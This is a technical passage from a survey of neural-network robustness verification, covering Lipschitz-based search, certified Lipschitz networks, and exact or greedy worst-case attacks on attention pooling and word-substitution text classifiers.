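ACT's result should be treated with caution. It typically took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds per image, including images that no other tool could certify in 100 seconds. Its method may be much better, but a fault that made it report robustness too easily would produce the same pattern. As Ladner and colleagues note, the benchmark contains hardly any images with known adversarial examples, so it may not expose such a fault. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on two other benchmarks as wrong. Vision transformers with planted errors, like the twenty cases in the original SoundnessBench, would test ACT better. Until it has been tested that way, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure for what exact search can prove about small transformers.

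## Search that relies on a bound on how fast the network can change

Exact verifiers use the network's weights, and the softmax and products inside attention make exact verification much harder. Other methods only run the network on chosen inputs, whatever layers it has. To draw conclusions about untested inputs, these methods also need a bound on how fast the margin can change as the input changes.

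### What the limit proves

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L·d. Suppose this holds for the margin, and every allowed input lies within r of some tested input. Take any allowed input x′ and a tested input z within r of it. Then

m(x′) ≥ m(z) − L·r ≥ (lowest tested margin) − L·r.

The right-hand side is a certified lower bound on m*, and the lowest tested margin is an upper bound. The two bounds differ by L·r, so after finitely many tests the margin of the best attack found is within L·r of m*.

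In the running example with c = 1, the steepest slope is 1, so L = 1. The margins at x = −0.7, 0 and 0.7 are 0.8, 1 and 0.58. Every point of the interval is within 0.35 of one of these three, so the margin is at least 0.58 − 0.35 = 0.23 everywhere, and the three tests prove the network robust.

The proof fails if L is too small. With c = 3, the same three tests give 0.4, 1 and 0.58. If we kept L = 1, we would wrongly conclude that the margin is at least 0.05, when it is −0.5 at x = −1. The correct constant, 3, gives a bound of −0.65, which is too low to prove robustness. We couldn't detect the mistake from the test results, because the margin changes by at most 0.6 between neighbouring tests, and L = 1 allows a change of up to 0.7 over the distance between them.

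### The cost of covering many pixels

With three test points per axis, an MNIST image of 784 pixels needs 3^784 tests, or about 10^374. Choosing the test points more cleverly can still leave far too many. If distance is the largest change to any pixel, the perturbation set is a box reaching ε in each direction. A test with margin m rules out errors only at distances below m/L, which is at most ε if no allowed input has a margin above L·ε. Two corners of the box differ by 2ε in at least one pixel, so no test can cover both. A proof would therefore need a separate test for each of the 2^784 corners, or about 10^236 tests.

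A single test is enough to prove robustness if the clean image's margin exceeds L·ε. Searches that run to completion restrict the adversary to a few pixels, or to a few parameters such as an angle of rotation.

### Testing where the bound is lowest

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, describe DeepGO, a tool that chooses its tests one at a time. Along a single input coordinate, each test gives a lower bound that falls away on both sides with slope L. The bounds from neighbouring tests meet in a valley, so together they look like the teeth of a saw. DeepGO repeats three steps:

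1. Find the lowest valley. Its height is a lower bound on the worst-case margin.
2. Run the network on the input at the bottom of that valley.
3. Replace the valley with two higher ones, one on each side of the new test.

The search stops when the lowest tested margin is within a tolerance of the lowest valley. The height of each new valley is halfway between the old valley and the margin just tested, so until the search stops, every round replaces a valley with two that are higher by at least half the tolerance. The search therefore ends after finitely many tests.

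The table shows the search on the running example with c = 1 and L = 1, starting from the two ends of the interval.

| New test | Margin there | Lower bound | Lowest margin found |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.4 | −0.55 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| −0.71 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.4 |

Three tests prove robustness, and five locate the worst-case margin to within 0.04.

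To search over several coordinates, DeepGO nests the searches, so that each test along the first coordinate is a complete search along the second, and so on. If searching one coordinate takes ten tests, searching eight takes 100 million. The running time depends on how many inputs the adversary may change rather than on the number of hidden units. On six small networks with two inputs, DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average, while a solver based on mixed-integer programming took about three minutes.

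Ruan and colleagues tested seven networks with up to 19 layers on MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, letting the adversary set eight chosen pixels to any value. In one case, the network's confidence that the image showed a 0 stayed at or above 74.36 percent for every setting of those pixels, so the prediction could not change. Such a result is a proof if L is valid, but it covers only changes to the eight chosen pixels.

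### Constants estimated from the search itself

A large L lowers the bound between tests and slows the search, so Ruan and colleagues also offer a version that estimates L during the search. The estimate is the steepest slope between neighbouring tests, multiplied by a factor above 1. They write that this "does not compromise the convergence", because the estimate exceeds the true constant once the tests fill the interval. That argument applies in the limit of infinitely many tests, but the search stops after finitely many.

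Suppose a network's margin is 1.5|x| − 0.5 on [−1, 1]. The margin is 1 at both ends, so the slope between them is zero, and multiplying that slope by any factor still gives an estimate of zero for L. The lower bound on the margin is then 1 across the whole interval. A search that starts from the ends therefore stops immediately and reports a worst-case margin of 1, although the true value is −0.5, at x = 0.

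The experiments section of the DeepGO paper doesn't say which version produced the results. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same estimate in a section whose heading refers to provable guarantees. Observed slopes give only a lower bound on L, as *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) points out, and a useful upper bound may be impossible to obtain. The CLEVER score fails for the same reason. A valid L has to come from a proof about the network's layers or weights.

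Even a derived constant needs checking. The formula that Ruan and colleagues print for the softmax layer uses the layer's inputs where the correct derivative uses its outputs. For two inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the printed formula gives a constant of 0.11, but the slope reaches 0.25 when the inputs are equal.

### Grids of changed images

Other methods replace the continuous perturbation set with a grid. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presents DLV, a tool that selects some values in the input or a hidden layer, changes them by fixed steps in every combination, and checks the predicted class each time. If the class never changes, DLV continues in the next layer with steps meant to be finer.

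Huang and colleagues state that the search is guaranteed to find any adversarial example that exists "for the given region and family of manipulations". This guarantee covers the whole region only if the steps are minimal, meaning that no step can jump over a different class and land back in the original one. They write that computing minimal steps is not practical. In their example, the inputs are points in a plane and the steps have length 1. All nine grid points in a square have the same class, although part of the square belongs to the other class. DLV found the error only after it moved to the first hidden layer.

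For large networks, DLV uses a rule of thumb to choose which values to change. On 500 MNIST images, it found errors for 52.3 percent when it could change up to 75 values in the first hidden layer, and for 98 percent when it could change up to 450. A failed search over 75 values is therefore weak evidence that the network is robust to changes in more values.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a Lipschitz constant can supply the missing condition. If the network's output can't change fast enough for an error to occur between grid points, checking the grid points is enough. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) combine this idea with a game in which one player picks a distinctive part of the image and the other changes pixels there by a fixed step τ. Monte Carlo tree search explores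 the possible moves. Each round follows a promising sequence, adds the next possible moves, and then plays at random until the class changes or the distance limit is reached. The search uses the distance to guide later rounds.

Wicker and colleagues conclude that "our algorithm is both sound and complete". This requires the search to explore the whole tree and τ to be at most 2ℓ/L. L is an upper bound on how fast the network's confidence in a class can change, and ℓ is the smallest difference in that confidence between any two images that the network classifies differently.

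No positive step meets this condition when pixels can take any real value. Two images just on either side of a decision boundary belong to different classes but have almost identical confidences, so ℓ is zero. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which gives a positive number but no proof. The search also cannot explore the whole tree, which they estimate has roughly 10^60 nodes for small images. In practice it stops after a set number of rounds without improvement, such as 10 or 20.

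The method works well as an attack. On a network that recognises traffic lights, it changed the prediction by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values, in 0.3 seconds per image. On MNIST, with a one-minute limit, it changed an average of 14.1 pixels, compared with 8.5 in published results for a gradient attack, so the examples it finds quickly are probably not the nearest ones.

In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) replace ℓ with the margin at each grid image, which is the top class's lead over the next. They also account for the size of a grid cell, whose centre in 784 dimensions is a Euclidean distance of 14τ from its corners. They require a margin of at least L·14τ at every grid image, whatever class the network gives it. Their theorem states that if this condition holds, the nearest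 adversarial image on the grid is at most 14τ farther away than the nearest one overall.

But this condition almost never holds when the perturbation set contains an adversarial example. The set then also contains a point on a decision boundary, where two classes tie. Some grid image lies within 14τ of that point, so its lead is at most L·14τ, and it can meet the condition only if its lead is exactly L·14τ. The theorem is therefore useful for proving robustness, but not for measuring the distance to an error.

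One can still build a complete attack from these parts by refining the grid until either a grid image is adversarial or the condition holds. The search ends if the network's worst-case margin is not exactly zero, because a fine enough grid contains an adversarial image if the margin is negative and meets the condition if it is positive. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of pixels, as Wu and colleagues prove for their game.

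They also compute separate upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Tree search finds adversarial examples, which give the upper bound. A second search gives the lower bound by expanding images in order of a proved minimum distance to an error. For one MNIST image, the nearest adversarial example found was 2.84 away in Euclidean distance, but the proved radius was only 0.012. Each round of the second search took minutes to hours.

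### DIRECT and image transformations

DIRECT, a 1993 algorithm by Jones and colleagues, avoids choosing L. It divides the perturbation set into boxes and tests the centre of each. For any given L, the lowest possible margin in a box is the margin at its centre minus L times the distance to its corners. DIRECT selects the boxes where this value is lowest for at least one L, and cuts them into thirds along their longest sides. It tends to select large boxes when L is large and boxes with low margins when L is small. As *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) explains, a second rule skips boxes that could improve the best value only negligibly.

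On the running example with c = 3, DIRECT tests 0, then −2/3 and 2/3, where the margins are 0.5 and 0.6. It then splits the left third and tests −8/9, where the margin is about −0.17. In five tests, it finds the error that PGD misses from every positive start.

Since DIRECT eventually splits every large box, the points it tests come arbitrarily close to every allowed input. *Lipschitz-inspired HALRECT Algorithm for Derivative-free Global Optimization* (2022) shows that continuity is enough for methods of this type to converge. *An Efficient Global Optimization Algorithm with Adaptive Estimates* (2022) says the guarantee holds when the algorithm "iterates indefinitely", so DIRECT is asymptotically complete. At any moment, the user can get r from the size of the largest remaining box, but without L there is no certificate.

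DIRECT can take a long time to find the error in the modified example, where only one start in a million leads to it. At the left end, a box centre first lands among the errors after 13 rounds of cutting. Through the first 11 rounds, every centre at that end has a margin of 1, the highest in the whole interval, so DIRECT gives the boxes there low priority.

DIRECT is most useful when there are few parameters. GeoRobust, the tool in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), searches over rotation, scaling, and horizontal and vertical shifts. The search has four dimensions regardless of the number of pixels, so the tool can examine large ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers. Even a plain grid with 20 values per parameter has only 160,000 images. If such a dense search finds no adversarial example, that is much stronger evidence of robustness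 than a failed search over all pixels. A certificate would also require a proved limit on how much the margin changes per degree of rotation or pixel of shift.

### Why the constant is a problem for transformers

Wu and colleagues state that all networks with bounded inputs are Lipschitz. The bound on the inputs is essential for transformers, because Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Brau and colleagues attribute this to the product of queries and keys.

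An example with three tokens shows why no single constant bounds how fast the output of dot-product self-attention can change. Each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and the three numbers are 0, B and −B. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the plain average, 0. If we increase this token slightly, its scores with the other two change in proportion to B, and weight shifts from −B to B. The output therefore changes at a rate of (1 + 2B²)/3, which is 1 for B = 1 and 67 for B = 10, and grows without limit as B increases.

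If all tokens stay between −B and B, a constant does exist. If every token changes by at most δ, the change in the values moves their weighted average by at most δ. Each score also changes by at most about 2Bδ, which shifts the weights and moves the average by at most about another 2B²δ. The constant is therefore at most 1 + 2B². Moving all three tokens in the example together gives a rate of 1 + 2B²/3, so this bound is less than three times too large. But multiplying the constants of successive layers also multiplies their overestimates. If the constant for each of twelve layers is three times too large, the product is about 530,000 times too large.

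Layer normalisation is worse because it divides each token by the spread of its entries, and as Brau and colleagues note, its gain grows without limit as that spread vanishes. Typical code adds a small number such as 10⁻⁵ to the variance, which caps the gain at about 316. A standard twelve-layer transformer has 25 such layers, which together contribute a factor of about 10^62 to the layer-by-layer product, so the resulting constant, though valid, is too large to help certify an image.

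Some researchers change the architecture instead. Replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance makes attention Lipschitz, but the Lipschitz constant grows with sequence length. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity for the attention scores and replaces layer normalisation with centring. Brau and colleagues write in their 2026 tutorial that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

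### Networks built with a known constant

For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far above the network's true constant. Li and colleagues note that Lipschitz bounds can be tight when training keeps them small. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. In Euclidean distance, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. An orthogonal matrix preserves length, so its constant is 1, as is that of a ReLU.

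If L is a constant for the map from the input to all class scores, the certified Euclidean radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, a single run of the network certifies a radius of 0.35. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 55ε. If the adversary may change every value, the radius of 0.35 therefore covers changes of only about 1.6/255 per value.

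Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the constant at 1:

- A penalty during training pushes each matrix towards an orthogonal one. The result is only approximate, and a constant of 1.01 in each of 100 layers multiplies to 2.7.
- A formula turns freely chosen numbers into an orthogonal matrix. For any square matrix θ, for example, the matrix exponential of θ minus its transpose is orthogonal.
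- The training algorithm moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices. LipNeXt does this, and replaces ordinary convolutions with orthogonal matrices and shifts of the image.

A small L alone does not make a network robust. Dividing all scores by 100 divides both L and the lead by 100, so the certified radius stays the same. Training must therefore also reward a large lead.

The certified radius is usually smaller than the distance to the nearest error, because the scores change more slowly than L allows along most of the path to that error. Signed distance classifiers are designed to remove this gap. In the two-class case, their score F(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary, with a sign that gives the class. The certificate is then exact, and the gradient of F has length 1 and lies along the line through x and the nearest boundary point. That point is x − F(x)·∇F(x), so one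 gradient step finds the smallest perturbation that causes an error. This works only if |F(x)| equals the distance, and L = 1 ensures only that |F(x)| does not exceed it.

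## Pooling layers for which the worst-case attack can be computed exactly

Some pooling layers make the worst case easy to find whatever their weights are, whereas signed distance classifiers make the nearest error easy to find only if training produces them exactly. The network has to process each token separately, pool the results into one vector, and apply a linear function to that vector. An attack can then work on one token at a time instead of trying every combination of tokens, of which there are far too many.

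A wrong class's lead over the correct class is b + c · p, where p is the pooled vector and the number b and the vector c come from the classifier's weights. The attacker tries to raise this lead, and the network errs when it reaches zero. The worst-case margin is minus the highest lead that any wrong class can reach, so the attack runs once for each wrong class. We assume that each token z_j can take any value in its own set Z_j, independently of the other tokens. A vision transformer meets this condition at its input if the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, because each token there comes from a separate patch of the image.

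### Sum, mean and max pooling

With sum pooling, the lead is b plus the sum of the terms c · z_j. Each term depends on only one token, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately and add up the results. If every entry of a token can change by at most ε, the best change raises its term by ε Σ|c_i|, as for a linear classifier. If the token can move a Euclidean distance of at most ρ, the largest increase is ρ‖c‖. If the token comes from a list, the attacker tries every candidate. For 100 tokens with ten candidates each, this takes 1,000 evaluations, whereas trying every combination would take 10^100. The same method works for mean pooling, which only divides the sum by the number of tokens.

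Max pooling takes the largest value across tokens in each coordinate. If every entry of every token varies within its own interval, the worst case can be computed separately for each coordinate i. The attacker raises entry i of the tokens to the upper ends of their intervals if c_i is positive, and lowers entry i of all tokens to the lower ends if c_i is negative.

This split fails if the entries of a token can't vary independently. With max pooling and tokens chosen from lists of candidates, finding the worst case is NP-hard, even if the function after the pooling is linear. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable becomes a token with two candidates, "true" and "false", and each clause becomes a coordinate. A candidate has a 1 in the coordinates of the clauses it satisfies and 0 elsewhere, so after max pooling every coordinate is 1 exactly when the chosen candidates satisfy every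 clause. If the lead is the sum of the coordinates minus the number of clauses, it can reach zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so an exact attack would solve 3-SAT.

### Attention pooling with a fixed query

In attention pooling, let h_j = c · v_j be the value of token j in the direction that matters for the lead. The pooled output in this direction is

(Σ exp(s_j) h_j) / (Σ exp(s_j)).

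Every token affects the weights of all the others through the denominator, so the attacker can't simply maximise each token's share of the output. Werner Dinkelbach's 1967 method for maximising ratios avoids this difficulty by asking whether the output can exceed a given level λ. Since the denominator is positive, the output exceeds λ exactly when

Σ exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) > 0.

With a fixed query, s_j and h_j depend only on token j, so each term of this sum can be maximised separately. Let H(λ) be the sum of these maxima. If H(λ) is negative, no allowed input gives an output of λ or more. If H(λ) is zero or positive, the maximising tokens form an input whose output is at least λ. Raising λ lowers every term, so H crosses zero exactly once, at the highest output the attacker can reach.

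Dinkelbach's method finds this point by repeatedly raising λ to the output of the best tokens found:

```
λ ← output on the clean input
repeat:
    for each token j:
        choose the z_j in Z_j with the largest exp(s_j)(h_j − λ)
    λ ← output on the chosen tokens
until λ stops rising
return the chosen tokens and λ
```

For example, suppose one token is fixed with score 0 and value 0. The attacker chooses a number t between 0 and 1, which gives a second token the score 4t and the value 1 − t. Raising t increases the attention on the second token but lowers its value. For a given level λ, the best choice is t = 0.75 − λ. Each round sets λ to the latest output. Starting from t = 0, where the output is 0.5, the next two outputs are 0.548 and 0.552, and further rounds change the result by less than 0.0001. The worst case is at t ≈ 0.2.

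An attack that tried only the two ends of the range would find outputs of 0.5 and 0, so it would miss the error if the lead is the output minus 0.53. Bounding the score and the value separately allows a score of 4 with a value of 1, which would give an output of 0.982. If the lead is the output minus 0.6, the network is robust, but this bound can't prove it.

### What the fixed-query theorem covers

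Ataei proves that the root of H is the exact worst case whenever the query is fixed and the tokens vary independently in closed and bounded sets. Using this result requires maximising each token's term. A token may have hundreds of entries, but its term depends only on its score and its value, which are both linear functions of the token. It is therefore enough to know which pairs of score and value the token can produce. These pairs form a shape in the plane that a program can describe exactly for common token sets.

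| Allowed changes to a token | Possible pairs of score and value | Where the term can be largest |
|---|---|---|
| List of m candidates | m points | at one of the points |
| Any mixture of m listed points | polygon with at most m corners | at a corner or one computable point on an edge |
| Box with r independent entries | polygon with at most 2r corners | at a corner or one computable point on an edge |
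| Ellipsoid | filled ellipse | at one of at most five points on its boundary |

A patch of 4 by 4 colour pixels has 48 values, so a box around it has about 3 × 10^14 corners, while the polygon has at most 96. The term always reaches its maximum somewhere on the polygon's boundary, because moving to a higher score increases a positive term, and moving to a lower score brings a negative term closer to zero. On an edge, the term can peak between the corners, as it did at t ≈ 0.2.

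Sorting the r entries of a box by the direction in which they move the pair gives the polygon in about r log r operations. Each evaluation of H then takes time proportional to the total number of corners. Bisection on λ finds the worst case to within a millionth of the values' range in about 20 evaluations.

The same calculation provides an attack and a certificate. The tokens that maximise the terms at the root form an allowed input that attains the worst case. No allowed input can do better, because the sum of the terms for any input is at most H, which is zero at the root. A certificate does not require the exact root, since any λ with H(λ) < 0 proves that the output always stays below λ. In the example, H(0.553) is about −0.003, so the output always stays below 0.553.

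Ataei applied the method to all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The perturbations changed the normalised tokens that each head reads, but not its query. Across 17,280 combinations of head, prompt, position and radius, the solver located each worst case to within 10⁻¹⁰ of the spread of the head's values on the clean input. The median time was 0.13 seconds. In a separate timing test with eight-dimensional tokens, the time grew from 0.11 seconds for ten tokens to 115 seconds for 10,000. Each worst case is for the output of one head in one direction, so the results don't show whether GPT-2's next word would change.

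In 2,880 of these cases, Ataei also ran an ordinary local search from several starting points. It matched the exact worst case to within a billionth of the spread every time. The attack was therefore optimal in practice, but confirming this required the exact solution.

If no change to a single token can raise the output, each token already maximises its own term at the current level, so H is zero and the output is the worst case. An attack that improves one token at a time therefore can't get stuck below the optimum, provided it finds the best choice for each token.

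### Scores in a box

The problem is simpler if the values h_j are fixed and each score can take any value in its own interval. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this case by checking at most K + 1 combinations for K tokens.

The proof has two steps. First, if only one score changes, raising it always moves the output towards that token's value, so the best score is at an end of its interval. This leaves 2^K combinations, the corners of the box of scores. Second, at the optimum, tokens with values above the output need their highest scores, and tokens with values below it need their lowest. If the tokens are sorted from highest value to lowest, the first m therefore have their highest scores and the rest their lowest, for some m from 0 to K.

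Suppose the values are 1, 0 and −1, and each exponentiated score exp(s_j) can take any value between 1 and 2. There are four combinations to check.

| m | Exponentiated scores | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0/3 = 0 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0/6 = 0 |

The maximum output is 0.25. Bounding each attention weight separately gives a higher limit of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, because the first weight is at most 2/4 = 0.5 and the third is at least 1/5 = 0.2. The output cannot reach 0.3 because the first weight is 0.5 only when the middle token has its lowest score, and the third is 0.2 only when the middle token has its highest.

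Running totals make each combination quick to evaluate, so sorting takes most of the time, about K log K operations. For 16 tokens, the sorted method took 0.0004 seconds, while checking all 65,536 corners took 0.11 seconds. The two methods' results agreed to within 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The sorted rule behind the reduction to K + 1 candidates predates *Vertex-Softmax*, although Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi present the reduction as a contribution. Karnik and Mendel used the rule in 2001 for fuzzy sets whose membership values are known only to within an interval, according to *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020). The formula in *Type-2 fuzzy reliability redundancy allocation problem and its solution* (2020) is the same weighted average with each weight in an interval. The algorithm there starts with an estimate of where the sorted list should switch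 from one end of the intervals to the other, computes the average, and moves the switch point until the switch point and the average agree. The new part of *Vertex-Softmax* is the rule's use inside a transformer verifier.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no valid bound using only the values and the score intervals can be tighter. Such a bound must hold for every network with those intervals, including one in which all combinations of scores can occur.

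The result is always a certificate, but it is an exact attack only if some allowed input produces the best combination of scores. This holds, for example, if each token's score depends on entries that don't affect its value, and each token varies independently. In the example with t, the score and the value depend on the same number, so the best score for the attacker comes with the worst value. The bound of 0.982 is therefore far above the true maximum.

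### Lists of allowed word substitutions

For text, the perturbation set often consists of synonyms. If each word has its own list of substitutes, computing the worst case for a fixed-query attention layer requires only the score and value of each candidate. A sentence of 20 words with ten candidates each has 10^20 versions, but evaluating H once takes only 200 terms, one per candidate, from which the largest is kept for each word. Thirty rounds of bisection therefore take 6,000 term evaluations.

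Ataei shows that the worst-case attack using listed substitutions can still be computed exactly even if the word that supplies the query can change. The attack runs once for each candidate query and keeps the best result.

The method requires that replacing a word changes only that word's key and value. This is true in the first attention layer if each substitute has the same number of tokens as the original. In later layers, every token depends on many words, so the lists no longer describe what the layer receives.

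If an attacker can change at most k words, the terms no longer vary independently, but the exact method needs only a small adjustment. For each level λ, it computes how much the best substitute for each word would raise that word's term, and uses the k largest gains. This follows a general rule, stated in *Convexification Techniques for Fractional Programs* (2023), that a single ratio of linear functions can be optimised in polynomial time if linear functions are easy to optimise over the same set of choices.

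### Greedy substitution and its guarantee

Most attacks on text classifiers choose substitutions greedily, making the change that helps most at each step until they reach the limit. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which this greedy method achieves a guaranteed share of the best possible result.

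The main condition is submodularity, or diminishing returns. Let f(A) be the highest score that the wrong class can reach if the attacker may change only the words in a set A. The function f is submodular if adding a word to A never increases f by more than adding the same word to a subset of A. If f is submodular, a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the largest possible increase.

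This guarantee is weaker than completeness. Suppose the wrong class needs its score to rise by 1. If the best attack raises it by 1.2, the greedy method is guaranteed to raise it by at least 0.76, so it may miss the error. But the guarantee can also certify robustness, because no attack can raise the score by more than 1.58 times the greedy increase. If the greedy increase is 0.6, no attack within the limit can raise the score by more than 0.95, so the network is robust.

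Lei and colleagues state the result for two kinds of network. One is a convolutional network that applies filters to short windows of words, takes the largest response of each filter, and adds these responses up. It must satisfy five conditions:

- The windows don't overlap.
- The activation function never decreases.
- Max pooling follows the filters.
- All output weights are zero or positive, and no softmax or dropout (random switching-off of units) follows.
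- No allowed substitution lowers the response of any filter.

The theorem also requires that each window contain only one word and that each word have only one substitute, but the paper leaves out both conditions.

Suppose a filter's response to a two-word window is 0, replacing each word adds 1, and another window has a fixed response of 1. Replacing either word alone leaves the largest response at 1, but replacing both raises it to 2. Each replacement therefore has no effect alone but adds 1 after the other, so returns don't diminish.

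Allowing several substitutes per word causes a similar failure even with one-word windows. Suppose there are three words and three filters, A, B and C, and every original word gives a response of 0 in every filter. The first word has two substitutes. One gives a response of 1 in filters A and B, and the other gives 1 in filter C. The second word has one substitute, which gives 1 in filter A, and the third has one, which gives 1 in filter B. The class score is the sum of the three pooled responses.

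If the attacker may change only the first word, the best score is 2, and allowing the third word as well doesn't improve it. If the attacker may change the first and second words, the best score is also 2, but allowing the third word raises it to 3. Allowing the third word therefore raises the score more when the attacker can already change more words, so f isn't submodular. The proof treats the difference between two maxima as if it were the maximum of the differences.

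The theorem holds when each window contains one word and each word has one substitute. If the windows contain one word but words have several substitutes, one can instead treat each substitute as a separate item and allow at most one item per word. Returns then diminish again, but the classical guarantee for the greedy method under this restriction is only half the optimum. Even with one substitute per word, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum unless P = NP, because the problem includes maximum coverage, for which Uriel Feige proved this limit in 1998.

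The other network is recurrent and reads the words in order, updating a single number after each one. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be concave and never decrease. Concavity is a strong restriction because ReLU is convex and the common tanh and sigmoid functions are concave only for positive inputs.

The networks in the paper's experiments don't meet these conditions, because the convolutional network uses overlapping windows of three words and the recurrent one has 512 hidden units. On fake-news articles, with up to 20 percent of the words changed, the ordinary greedy attack fooled the convolutional network on 28.4 percent of the articles. A version that used gradients to choose five words and tried their combinations reached 45.4 percent. Lei and colleagues attribute part of this difference to random noise from dropout, which stayed on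 during the attack, but whatever the cause, the greedy attack missed many errors.

### Attention breaks diminishing returns

Attention weights must sum to one, so two substitutions together can change the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the first of three words has an exponentiated score of 1 and a value of 1, and its substitute has a value of 2. The other two words each have an exponentiated score of 9.5 and a value of 0, and their substitutes lower each score to 0.5. The attacker may change two words.

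| Words changed | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| first | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| second | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| first and second | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| second and third | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Changing the third word raises the output by 0.04 on its own, but by 0.41 after the second word has changed. The greedy attack changes the first word and then one of the others, which raises the output by a total of 0.18. This is 29 percent of the largest possible increase, so the 63 percent guarantee fails even for a single attention layer with a fixed query.

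The exact method finds the best pair. At λ = 0.05, changing the first word raises its term by 1 and changing either of the others raises its term by 0.45, so the method starts with the same pair as the greedy attack. At λ = 0.18, the gains are 1 for the first word and 1.64 for each of the others, so the method switches to the second and third words. At λ = 0.5, those two words still have the largest gains and H is zero, which proves that 0.5 is the maximum.

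Some ratios have diminishing returns, and *Fractional 0-1 programming and submodularity* (2020) characterises which ones. But full transformers violate this condition on real text. For BERT, a widely used language model, *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) describes a film review where one substitution raised the attack's score by 0.0024 after a few other changes and by 0.0281 after more of them. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) reports another counterexample for BERT on IMDB film reviews. These examples show that the guarantee doesn't apply to BERT in general, but they don't show how far greedy attacks on it fall short of the worst case.

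### When one pixel moves several tokens

The split into separate terms for each token fails if the same pixel affects several tokens, as happens with overlapping patches and in any layer after a convolution or self-attention. With sum or mean pooling, the worst case can still be computed exactly as long as the tokens are linear functions of the pixels, because the attacker can then group the terms by pixel instead of by token.

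For attention pooling, shared pixels make the problem NP-hard even with a fixed query and fixed values. The proof uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each node i has one pixel x_i between −1 and 1. Each link between nodes i and k has two tokens with value 1, one with score x_i − x_k and one with score x_k − x_i. There is also one token with score 0 and value 0.

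If E is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the link tokens, the output is E/(E + 1), so the attacker wants E as large as possible. E is a convex function of the pixels, so it reaches its maximum at a point where every pixel is −1 or 1. At such a point, a link contributes about 7.5 to E if its two nodes are in different groups and 2 if they are in the same group, so the maximum cut can be computed from the highest output.

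A verifier can still treat the tokens as if they varied independently. This only adds inputs to the set it checks, so any certificate it produces is valid, but an attack it finds may be impossible.

### Budgets shared across tokens

The problem is easy when the limit is on the number of changed words, as above, but other shared limits make it harder. If each substitution has its own penalty and the total penalty is capped, choosing the best substitutions is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. When the penalties are small whole numbers, dynamic programming solves it quickly by going through the words in order and recording the best sum of terms for each total penalty so far.

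*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) uses the same technique when a rule limits which sequences of binary tokens are allowed. The program reads the tokens in order and records the best sum for each state of a simple machine that checks the rule. For one attention head with a fixed query, this finds the exact worst case in polynomial time.

When the total Euclidean change to an image is limited, the attacker must divide a continuous budget among the tokens. For sum pooling, there is still a formula for the worst case: with n tokens and a total change of at most B, the lead rises by at most B√n ‖c‖. For attention pooling, dynamic programming over a fine grid of budget shares can find the largest rise to within a tolerance.

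### Several attention heads

Transformers usually add the outputs of several heads. Each head has its own scores and denominator, so the total is a sum of ratios, and no single level λ turns it into a sum of separate terms. A change that helps the attacker in one head may hurt the attacker in another.

With enough heads, the exact problem is NP-hard even if every query is fixed. This follows from a reduction from 3-SAT, in which each variable becomes a token with the candidates "true" and "false", and each clause becomes a head. In each head, candidates that satisfy the clause have value 1 and a very high score, and all others have value 0 and a low score. The head's output is then close to 1 if at least one chosen candidate satisfies the clause, and 0 if none does. The sum over all heads can come close to the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution.

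General sums of ratios become hard to maximise with fewer terms. *Convexification Techniques for Fractional Programs* notes that maximising the sum of just two ratios of linear functions is NP-hard when the variables satisfy linear inequalities. According to *Quadratic Transform for Fractional Programming in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2025), problems with 20 ratios already take too long to solve globally. For comparison, GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer.

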